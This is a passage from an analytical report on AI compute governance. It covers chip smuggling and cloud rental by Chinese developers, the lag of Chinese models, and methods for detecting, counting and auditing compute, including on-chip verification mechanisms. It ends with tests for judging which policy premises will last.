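SemiAnalysis estimates more smuggling than Epoch AI, whose median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents at the H100's power use, or 1.4 million with a newer mix of chips like OpenAI's. Both numbers fall within Epoch AI's range, and SemiAnalysis may also have counted chips that arrived in 2026. *Trade data consistent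 with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) covers a single route and finds a trade pattern consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025.

Individual cases of smuggling are harder to establish than the total. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Grunewald also describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-center capacity.

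In most of the cases Grunewald lists, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business could explain. These cases do not contradict the physical claim, since the sellers handed over the chips willingly. The government either did not know who the real user was or did not act in time. According to reports that Rhodium Group cites, the Commerce Department held up Megaspeed's blacklisting for months. It acted on November 23, 2026, after the case had become a public scandal.

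Chinese companies may have obtained even more compute by renting it legally than through smuggling. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article by the Russian outlet ServerNews about a *South China Morning Post* story, puts the foreign compute that Chinese companies use remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026. The forecast for the end of 2027, before the new rule, was 2.8 million.

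Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The other figures roughly support this. Of the 3 million H100-equivalents available to China, 2 million inside the country and 1 million rented, 1.66 million (55%) were smuggled or rented. Counting the chips that China made or bought legally during 2026 would lower this share. Either way, Chinese developers had perhaps twice the compute they would have had if controls on shipping and renting chips had been perfectly enforced.

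### How far behind Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trailed closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared since.

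Other measures show a similar or somewhat longer delay. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, matches Epoch AI's earlier figure on a broad index, although Epoch AI found a longer gap on cybersecurity tasks. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at its October launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and it cost twice as much to use.

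Raschka points out that the true gap may be longer than his number, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A gap in days also doesn't measure how much capability improved in that time. Closed models took 84 days to gain 14 points, from a score of 323 to Kimi's 337, and then gained about 31 more in the next 93 days. When the frontier speeds up, a constant delay means a growing difference in capability.

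It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from chips. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date, almost twice as far as Kimi. Skill, priorities and the decision to publish weights evidently matter a great deal, as does distillation from stronger American models, which chip controls don't prevent.

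Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, has had access to American chips. It rents compute overseas, and Chinese financing filings indicate that it also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong evidence that the controls leaked, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a developer that cannot get the chips.

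### What Chinese developers expect to lose

The developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed people cited by The Business Times. Another source told the newspaper that the new restrictions could delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

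Raschka's method can translate the Moonshot report into a delay. A model's gap grows by one day each day until its developer releases a better one. If every major release arrives 64 days behind the frontier and the next follows six months later, the average gap over the cycle is 64 + 91, or about 155 days. With a year between releases, it is 64 + 183, or about 247 days. Losing overseas compute would add about three months to the average gap, and more if each release also came out further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

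A calculation using the capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a similar result. A developer with half as much training compute and the same methods would score about 0.12 points lower (0.168 × ln(2)). At the frontier's average pace of 0.55 points a year, that is a delay of about two and a half months. This counts only training runs, and a developer that also had to give up experiments would probably fall further behind.

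Both results are rough, and the Moonshot report is an anonymous account of what a company expects when it has reason to complain about the rule. But both suggest that halving China's compute would delay its developers by months rather than years.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and one of the sources also attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. These safeguards and the chip rule took effect at around the same time, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much each contributed. Comparing developers could help. A developer that already trains mainly on Chinese chips should lose little from the rule, so any slowdown there would point to the safeguards.

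### The case that controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point out that only about a tenth of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to China, even though it has a large economy, plenty of engineers and several capable AI companies. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute much of Huawei's difficulty in scaling up to export controls. Companies have also rented servers from drone distributors, which they probably would not do if they could get enough chips in the ordinary way.

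On this view, a three-month gap at a time of heavy leakage shows that China was catching up with the help of American chips, which is a reason to stop the leaks. Compute will also matter more if AI takes over AI research, since a developer with more chips could then run more automated researchers. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and other advocates of tight controls as believing that the United States has limited time to use its lead. They add that the United States can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China does too.

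If they are right, Moonshot and others will release major models less often in 2027, and the gap will grow well beyond three months. The change should be largest at companies that relied most on overseas data centers. The growing gap should last for several years because Chinese factories cannot quickly replace the lost compute.

### The case that they failed

Critics can point out that the controls were supposed to keep China from competitive AI and did not. After four years of controls, Chinese developers are closer to the public frontier than they were in early 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue, whereas almost nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

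The controls may also have reduced China's dependence on American chips, and withholding chips has little effect on a country that no longer buys them. Mills reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese designers reached 41%. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the shift to go much further. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that selling to China would keep it reliant on American technology.

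This account predicts that the November rule will cause a short disruption. Chinese companies would move to smaller sites, new intermediaries and domestic chips, and their models would still be three to six months behind at the end of 2027. Chinese chipmakers would grow faster by gaining the customers that overseas data centers lost.

Rhodium Group's projections show how much depends on the size of China's chip industry, which both sides sometimes treat as settled. The table gives the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

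| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, Chinese production grows quickly | 2030, Chinese production grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Washington strictly enforces controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every column of the table. But if Chinese production grows quickly, the ratio under strict enforcement in 2030 is only 5 to 1, the same as under a permissive policy with slow Chinese growth. The table cannot settle the critics' main objection, because they believe strict enforcement helps make Chinese production grow quickly. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely.

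### Which claims held

Using a chip still requires the consent of whoever holds it. Better algorithms, new training methods and four years of effort by well-funded companies have not changed that. Chinese developers got American chips by buying them, renting them or paying someone to smuggle them. The premise was always limited, though, because a government can withhold chips from chosen users only if it reliably knows who holds each chip and who the customers are.

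The political claim held only in its loosest form. The United States has kept some restriction on chip sales to China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. But it also abandoned a worldwide licensing rule four months after issuing it, reversed itself on the H20, permitted the more powerful H200, and left a known gap open for at least three years. This record does not support a plan that needs steady enforcement over a decade.

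The strategic claim held for computing power but much less for models. Chinese companies have far fewer chips than their American competitors, and export controls are very probably one reason. Yet their best public models are only about three months behind. It is still unknown how much further behind they would be without rented and smuggled chips, because nobody seriously tried to deny them both until November 2026. Available estimates are a few additional months. That could help a government that needs a short lead to negotiate or slow down safely, but it would not keep a dangerous capability from a rival for long.

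## Whether computing power can be seen and counted

A government that wants to withhold chips has to know where they are and who uses them. Early researchers thought this was possible because large-scale computing takes up space, draws a lot of power and comes in units that an inspector can count. An overseer might want to detect four things, and each is harder than the one before:

- a data center: whether a building holds a large AI cluster, and roughly how large
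- the chips inside it: how many there are, of which type, and who owns them
- the kind of work: whether the chips are training models, running experiments or serving customers
- the purpose of a model: what a developer trained a particular model to do, and on what data

### The argument from buildings and power

The early case for detectability was about very large projects. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineer's survey of the field, Ansari (2026) reports that BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out in a city. The 10^26 FLOP run in the worked example draws about 280 times as much power and needs correspondingly more cooling.

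Counting computing power looked even easier, because chipmakers publish the speed of their products. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed gives the most that a cluster can do. President Biden's executive order used this measure when it required companies to report the large clusters they hosted. The requirement covered clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 101,000 H100 chips at peak speed.

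Sastry and colleagues conceded that an owner could conceal a site and that finding a building does not reveal the work inside. According to Ansari, power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Ansari also found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

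### Estimating a data center from outside

Epoch AI's public table of large data centers draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building also gives an indication of its power. The rest is a conversion:

H100-equivalents ≈ (site power ÷ power per chip) × H100-equivalents per chip

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. It also says the largest AI data centers today are approaching a gigawatt. Suppose an outsider knew only that Colossus 2 had one gigawatt of power. At 1,450 watts per H100, the site could hold 690,000 H100s. At 2,090 watts per GB200, it could hold 478,000 GB200s, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. The type of chip alone changes the estimate of computing power by a factor of 1.75. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million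 would fit a site with about 1.24 gigawatts of GB200s, or one with less power and newer chips.

Misidentifying the chips can cause an even larger error. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's Horinger site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Someone who thought it contained GB200s would have estimated 206,000 H100-equivalents.

Even with reliable information about power, estimates remain uncertain. OpenAI disclosed its total capacity, but the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the company is still 75% above the lower end. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a leading developer from a start-up, but too wide to check compliance with an exact limit.

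Measuring a known site is also much easier than finding every site. Epoch AI's table covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Most of the rest is probably in smaller or uncataloged data centers that nobody is trying to hide, but a treaty inspector would still have to account for it. Ansari warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if developers learn to spread it across many sites.

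### Comparing sales with owners

Chip sales give a more complete total, because a few companies make nearly all AI chips and most of them publish audited revenue. Epoch AI counts 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million of these, and China had about 2 million. Everyone else, from newer cloud companies to universities, had the remaining 3.8 million or so, and no public register lists them all.

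The two sets of numbers are not fully independent, because Epoch AI derives most of its ownership estimates by dividing up the sales. A better check compares different kinds of record for the same company. Estimates from power capacity and from the cloud bill differ by about 10% for OpenAI, but by much more for Anthropic. Smuggled chips, perhaps 3% of the total by Epoch AI's median estimate, appear in the sales figures but not in later records.

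The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI estimates that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled, because the average chip went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. A registry that recorded only the number of chips would have missed a good part of the growth.

Peak speed is an imperfect unit too. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newer hardware was evidently better at running agents than its peak speed suggests. An inspector who counts chips exactly but rates them by peak speed can therefore misjudge the growth in the work they can do by a factor of almost two.

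### Why counting hardware lasted better

An error of that size is tolerable for many purposes. Counting the operations in a single training run has been more difficult, partly because few people can see them. A chip leaves a record with its maker, its buyer and often a landlord, and it adds to somebody's electricity bill. These parties have different interests, so their records can be checked against each other. The operations in a training run appear mainly in the developer's logs. Outsiders usually overestimated Claude's training compute, and they learned this only because Anthropic told them.

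A training run also has no natural boundary, so someone has to decide whether to count synthetic data, failed attempts and distillation. The number of chips, by contrast, doesn't depend on how their owner uses them, so developers had the same number to account for when they moved from pretraining toward reinforcement learning.

Hardware thresholds still go out of date. By late 2026, Colossus 2 had about fifteen times the capacity that would have triggered the 2023 reporting duty, and a cloud company's site in Denton, Texas, also exceeded the threshold. This is less damaging than what happened to the 10^26 training threshold, which began to miss frontier models. The hardware threshold still covers the largest clusters, along with more of the smaller ones. But a fixed hardware threshold can also start to miss cases if it is meant to cover a particular dangerous capability, because better algorithms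 let smaller clusters reach that capability.

Better chips also make a run of fixed size harder to see, because it draws less power. The 29,000 H100s in the worked example need 42 megawatts, at 1,450 watts each. GB200s with the same total computing power need 24 megawatts.

backslashN raises this problem for Plan A, a proposed framework for slowing AI development. In backslashN's account, Plan A would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, there are far more such clusters than its designers expected. Governments could watch the 39 sites in Epoch AI's table that are large enough for such a run, but each fall in the required compute adds smaller ones that are harder to find.

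### Telling what the chips are doing

To bill customers, cloud companies already collect much of the relevant information: which chips a customer used, for how many hours, and how the chips were connected. Ansari reports that programs trained on such signals, including power draw and network traffic, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

That accuracy is less impressive when training is rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 customers are training models, and the program classifies 95% of each group correctly. It flags 9 or 10 of those 10 customers and about 50 of the other 990, so only about one flag in six is correct. The accuracy figure also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who want to disguise their work.

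The sensor does not have to belong to the company under inspection. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an external sensor measured the electric current going into a GPU. Comparing the measurements with a reference recording allowed a check on whether the GPU was doing the work its operator had declared, provided the recording was sound. A laboratory test on one GPU is far from showing that the method works in a hall with 100,000, but it suggests that an inspector may be able to check some claims without reading anyone's code.

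Developers can also publish information about their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

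*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety research. Among R&D work carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these estimates conservative. They exclude projects that improve both safety and capability, as well as compute for classifiers that screen for misuse. Anthropic also said that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of overall effort.

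These are Anthropic's own numbers for a single week, and the company described the measurements as prototypes. Comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent checks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

Financial records provide a rough check in the meantime. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. A reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue implies another $2.7 billion for serving customers, so R&D took about 60% of the total. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took less than a third of the total, according to Downing. Investors can sue over false statements in a securities filing, so its figures are more credible than those in a blog post. But a company has no reason to separate safety research from the rest in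 its filing.

### An audit of GPU-hours

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system that would make the separation routine. A company would log every job run on its chips, including the GPU-hours used, who started it, and the code and data involved. People and AI systems would then classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, but a government could use the same records for other rules.

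Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| R&D that does not advance capabilities | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The numbers are illustrative but close to what is known about Anthropic. In the table, R&D that does not advance capabilities makes up 4 of the 68 points of R&D, or 6%, which matches the share that Anthropic reported for safety research.

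Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction f of that category's compute were in the wrong place, the chance that at least one misfiled project turned up would be

1 − (1 − f)^30

This comes to 96% if a tenth of the compute is misfiled, but only 45% if a fiftieth is. Both figures depend on a reader being able to recognize a misfiled project from its description, which may be optimistic.

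Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary between capabilities research and other work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than label capabilities research as harmless, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because they want companies to have compute left for safety research and for giving outsiders access to the models.

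Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's job in two. The auditor has to confirm that the compute in view is doing what the company claims, and that there is no other compute out of view. For the second task there is a simple identity:

chips × hours in the period = logged GPU-hours + idle GPU-hours

Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 was 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Over two weeks, that comes to about 400 million H100-hours that the company's log would have to account for. But Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 280 million to 580 million, so an auditor could not use an outside estimate to confirm that the log was complete. The auditor would also need delivery records and rental contracts, and probably permission to walk through the buildings.

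Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, an audit could keep the error to about 6% even when a company had strong reasons to mislead it. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, it makes little difference to a disclosure like the one in the table, where capabilities research takes about two-thirds. It matters far more under the 15% cap they discuss in their post announcing *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, because a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed system, not the result of a trial audit, and Dean and Larsen express little confidence in any particular detail of the post. Still, an error of 6% would be much better than that of outside estimates, which can be wrong by 30% or more for a company's total and do not divide that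 total by purpose.

### Hardware that could report on itself

An audit relies on the company's cooperation and on people who understand its code. Several researchers have proposed building part of the auditing into the chips. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Eight could be deployed now in at least one form, mostly because they are administrative measures such as billing records, export controls and physical inspections. Another five need only engineering work, and six still need research. The last is speculative and would require several governments to each approve a training run cryptographically before it could start. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to seeing and counting compute.

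| Mechanism | What an overseer could learn | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Deployable for rough detection |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building | Deployable, but labor-intensive |
| Chip registry | Who holds a chip after its first sale | Near-term |
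| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research |
| Workload attestation | Which program ran | Needs research |
| Proof of training | How a developer produced a particular model | Needs research |

Location checks are the most promising of those not yet in use. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

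distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server's challenge within 10 milliseconds must be no more than 1,500 kilometers from that server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already contains a secure component that could answer the challenge.

On-chip metering is further off than it looks. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and they do little to stop an owner who wants to change the counts.

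Learning what a developer trained a particular model for is the hardest task. Ansari quotes an assessment by Heim and others that detailed verification of workloads is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". One proposed solution uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran without revealing the program. The versions Ansari reviewed worked on one GPU at a time, while a frontier training run takes thousands. Another proposal is proof of training, in which the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and an inspector repeats short stretches of the training to see whether the results match. Nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

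Ansari thinks such hardware could be breakable as long as tampering left evidence that inspectors could find later, which is roughly how the International Atomic Energy Agency works at nuclear sites. Time is the greater difficulty. One estimate is that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the world's chips had them. If the work had started in April 2026, it would have finished between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. By then China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and the countries that control chipmaking today might no longer be able to require this design.

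Until such tools exist, a strict agreement would have to rely on cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Inspectors cannot yet verify that a running data center is only answering customers' questions.

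## How to tell a lasting premise from one tied to its period

In October 2023, a handful of companies made nearly all advanced chips, and a training run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold would have been larger than any before it. Three years later, policymakers could still rely on the concentration of chipmaking, but some frontier models had been trained with less compute than the threshold. Both statements were accurate in 2023, so their accuracy could not have shown which one would last. Economics, philosophy and military planning each offer part of a better check.

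### When a policy changes the facts it relies on

Economists had a similar problem in the 1970s. From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Some economists inferred from their statistical models that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argued that this did not follow, even if the models forecast well.

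One of his examples starts with a company that sees the price of its product rise. If only its own product has become more valuable, it should produce more. If all prices are rising, it should not. The company can't tell which is happening, so it assumes that a share θ of any unexpected rise is specific to its own market. Across the whole economy, this gives

output above trend = θ × β × (actual price level − expected price level)

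where β measures how strongly companies respond to a better price. A government that raises inflation from 2% to 6% without warning creates a gap of 4 points, and output rises. Once companies expect 6%, the gap disappears and so does the extra output.

The share θ changes too. It equals τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If the two are equal, θ is 0.5. If a new policy triples σ², θ falls to 0.25, and even a surprise has only half its earlier effect.

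The Phillips curve thus reflected how people behaved under the policies of the time, and a new policy gave them a reason to behave differently. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. Lucas added that forecasters kept their models accurate by re-estimating them often, so a good short-term record did not show that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

The American chip rules of 2022 are a close parallel. A chip's connection speed was a reasonable way to recognize an AI chip until the rules gave Nvidia a reason to reduce it, as the company did with the H800.

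The Lucas critique fits the 10^26 threshold less well. The link between training compute and capability depends on developers' decisions, and a rule that burdens large training runs gives them a reason to change those decisions. But reporting duties cost little compared with a frontier model, and developers turned to reinforcement learning mainly because it worked. Lucas noted that technological change can also change such a relationship, and that explains this case better.

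### Which changes a relation can survive

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, more generally called a relation invariant if it would still hold under some range of changes, including deliberate changes to the things it relates. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both, but nailing the needle in place does not prevent the storm. Kaplan's objection to limits on pretraining loss is similar, since a company could let its loss get worse without making its product less capable.

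Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrowed an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, in which someone measures how a car's speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. The measured relationship holds on a flat, dry road but fails on a hill, in a headwind or after a change to the engine. The physical laws governing the engine hold in all of these conditions. A scaling law fitted to one family of models is like the pedal measurements, because it predicts well until developers change the training recipe. The need for lithography machines is more like the physics of the engine, because every recipe so far has needed advanced chips, which these machines help make.

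Any relation survives some changes. Suppose that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day are dimes, to take another of Woodward's examples. That stays true wherever Mars is, but it isn't useful. To be useful, a relation has to survive the changes that matter in its field. In economics, these include changes in prices and in what people know. In AI governance, they include new training methods, cheaper or scarcer chips, and the policies themselves. Woodward also allowed that a relation might hold only for a limited period and still be useful within it.

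### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

Governments have limited time to check their premises, and assumption-based planning helps them choose which ones to check. The research organization RAND developed the method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. The second definition needs a period because "without a planning time horizon, every assumption is vulnerable".

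An analysis of one Army plan found 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. The plan assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other countries. The analysis did not class this assumption as important, because the Army would have operated the same way without allies. It did class as important the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective, because the whole plan depended on it.

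For each assumption that is both important and vulnerable, planners choose a signpost, an event that would show the assumption is failing. They also choose a shaping action, which helps keep the assumption true, and a hedging action, which prepares for its failure. For a policy that depends on ASML's monopoly, a Chinese EUV machine in regular production would be a signpost, and a ban on selling EUV machines to China is a shaping action. Better tests of what models can do would be a hedge, because these work no matter who makes the chips.

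In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on the same method, Dewar warns that organizations with a successful plan often forget its assumptions, which then remain only in routine procedures. Something like this may have happened with the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The federal government chose the figure in 2023 to cover the next generation of models, and California used it again in a law that took effect in 2026, by which time that generation had arrived.

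### Six tests

The following tests combine these ideas with the record of the premises since 2018. They are a synthesis, and neither Lucas, Woodward nor Dewar proposed them. A premise is more likely to last if:

1. its cause lies in physical plant, capital or construction times, and not in a training method
2. it states a direction or a ranking, and not a fixed number
3. what it describes takes years to replace
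4. several independent causes support it
5. it has already survived a known change in how developers build AI
6. acting on it does not undermine it

A physical cause and slow replacement often go together, but not always. Packaging plants are physical, yet TSMC increased its packaging capacity about sevenfold in three years. Much of TSMC's lead in fabrication comes from its engineers' experience, which isn't physical, and SMIC has spent many years trying to match it.

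A 2023 podcast shows why fixed numbers go out of date. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Heim and Wiblin, 2023), Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, guessed that fewer than 30 organizations in the world were doing training runs on more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five hyperscalers had 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 5,800 clusters of that size, so the number of such organizations must now be far higher. Heim also suggested that a government overseeing large training runs could ask cloud providers who their large customers were, which would be easier than finding every developer. That suggestion did not depend on the number of organizations, and it is still reasonable.

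Having more supporting causes makes a premise more likely to last only if each cause would be enough on its own. Suppose that each of three causes has an 80% chance of lasting for five years, independently of the others. If any one of them is enough to support the premise, its chance of surviving is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. If the premise needs all three, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%. The case for compute thresholds needed every link in its chain from compute to harm. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the causes are. For example, TSMC's money and experience both come from its large sales, so a loss of customers would weaken both.

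The shift to reasoning models in late 2024 is the most informative change of method so far. Developers still bought the same kinds of chips from the same factories, but the size of a pretraining run became a worse guide to capability. Nobody judging a premise in 2018 or 2023 had this evidence.

### Eight statements from 2018 to 2024

The table applies the tests to eight dated statements. The fifth test counts only changes that came before the statement's date, such as the move from ordinary processors to GPUs around 2012 or the later rise of language models. An asterisk marks a clear "yes" or "no" that wrongly predicted whether the statement would last. The two statements with mixed results have no asterisks.

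| Statement | Physical cause | No fixed number | Slow to replace | Several causes | Survived a change | Not undermined by use | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang, 2018: hardware is more centralized and easier to monitor than software and data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held |
| OpenAI, 2018: compute for the largest runs doubles every 3.4 months | No | No | No | Partly | Yes* | Yes* | Failed |
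| Khan, 2021: lithography machines are a chokepoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held |
| US export rules, 2022: Washington can keep advanced chips from China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Biden's executive order, 2023: 10^26 FLOP picks out the models that need scrutiny | No | No | No | No | No | No | Failed |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024: frontier developers need far more compute than almost anyone else has | No* | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Held |
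| Sastry and colleagues, 2024: large clusters are conspicuous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024: Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Mixed |

Hwang's statement does well because it compares hardware with software and data without saying how concentrated hardware has to be. He also discussed the most likely change at the time, a move from GPUs to chips built only for machine learning. Many of the companies designing these chips had no factories and would need manufacturers such as TSMC. A reader in 2018 could therefore have expected chipmaking to stay concentrated even if these chips replaced GPUs. The answer to the last test is only "partly" because Hwang himself warned about substitutes.

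The 3.4-month doubling of compute depended on companies' willingness to raise their spending very quickly, which could change from one budget to the next. Danny Hernandez, a co-author of OpenAI's analysis, later said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that spending was perhaps growing two- to fourfold a year, while compute had been growing tenfold.

The 10^26 threshold fails every test. It had no track record, because no model had reached it. It was also well known by then that better algorithms need less compute, which is the main reason to doubt the threshold. According to the earlier interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, OpenAI had found that new algorithms made AI systems 25 times as efficient at the same tasks as they were in 2012.

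Nvidia's position also looked less secure than TSMC's in 2018. A competitor could design a chip without building a factory, and Google already claimed that its own chips ran trained models 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary processors of the time. Nvidia replied that the comparison left out its latest products. Hwang thought it was unclear whether specialized chips would displace GPUs. For years they did not, and Nvidia was still dominant when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. The tests can help identify a premise that may be vulnerable, but they can't predict when it will fail. A government that ignored Nvidia in 2018 because the company's lead might end would have given up a useful point of control for at least six years.

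### Where the tests give the wrong answer

The 3.4-month trend passed the fifth test because it had already continued through several changes of method since 2012. It still broke, because it was driven by money rather than by a method. It also passed the sixth test, since a government that planned for the trend would have done little to change it, but the trend was unsustainable anyway. Both tests can find particular weaknesses in a premise, but passing them is weak evidence that it will last.

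The premise that frontier AI needs a lot of compute fails the first test, because its main support in 2024 was that models improved with larger training runs. The premise still held, since developers changed their methods but found other uses for large amounts of compute, such as reinforcement learning and experiments. A more cautious reader might have wrongly rejected it in 2024 because it depended on a training method.

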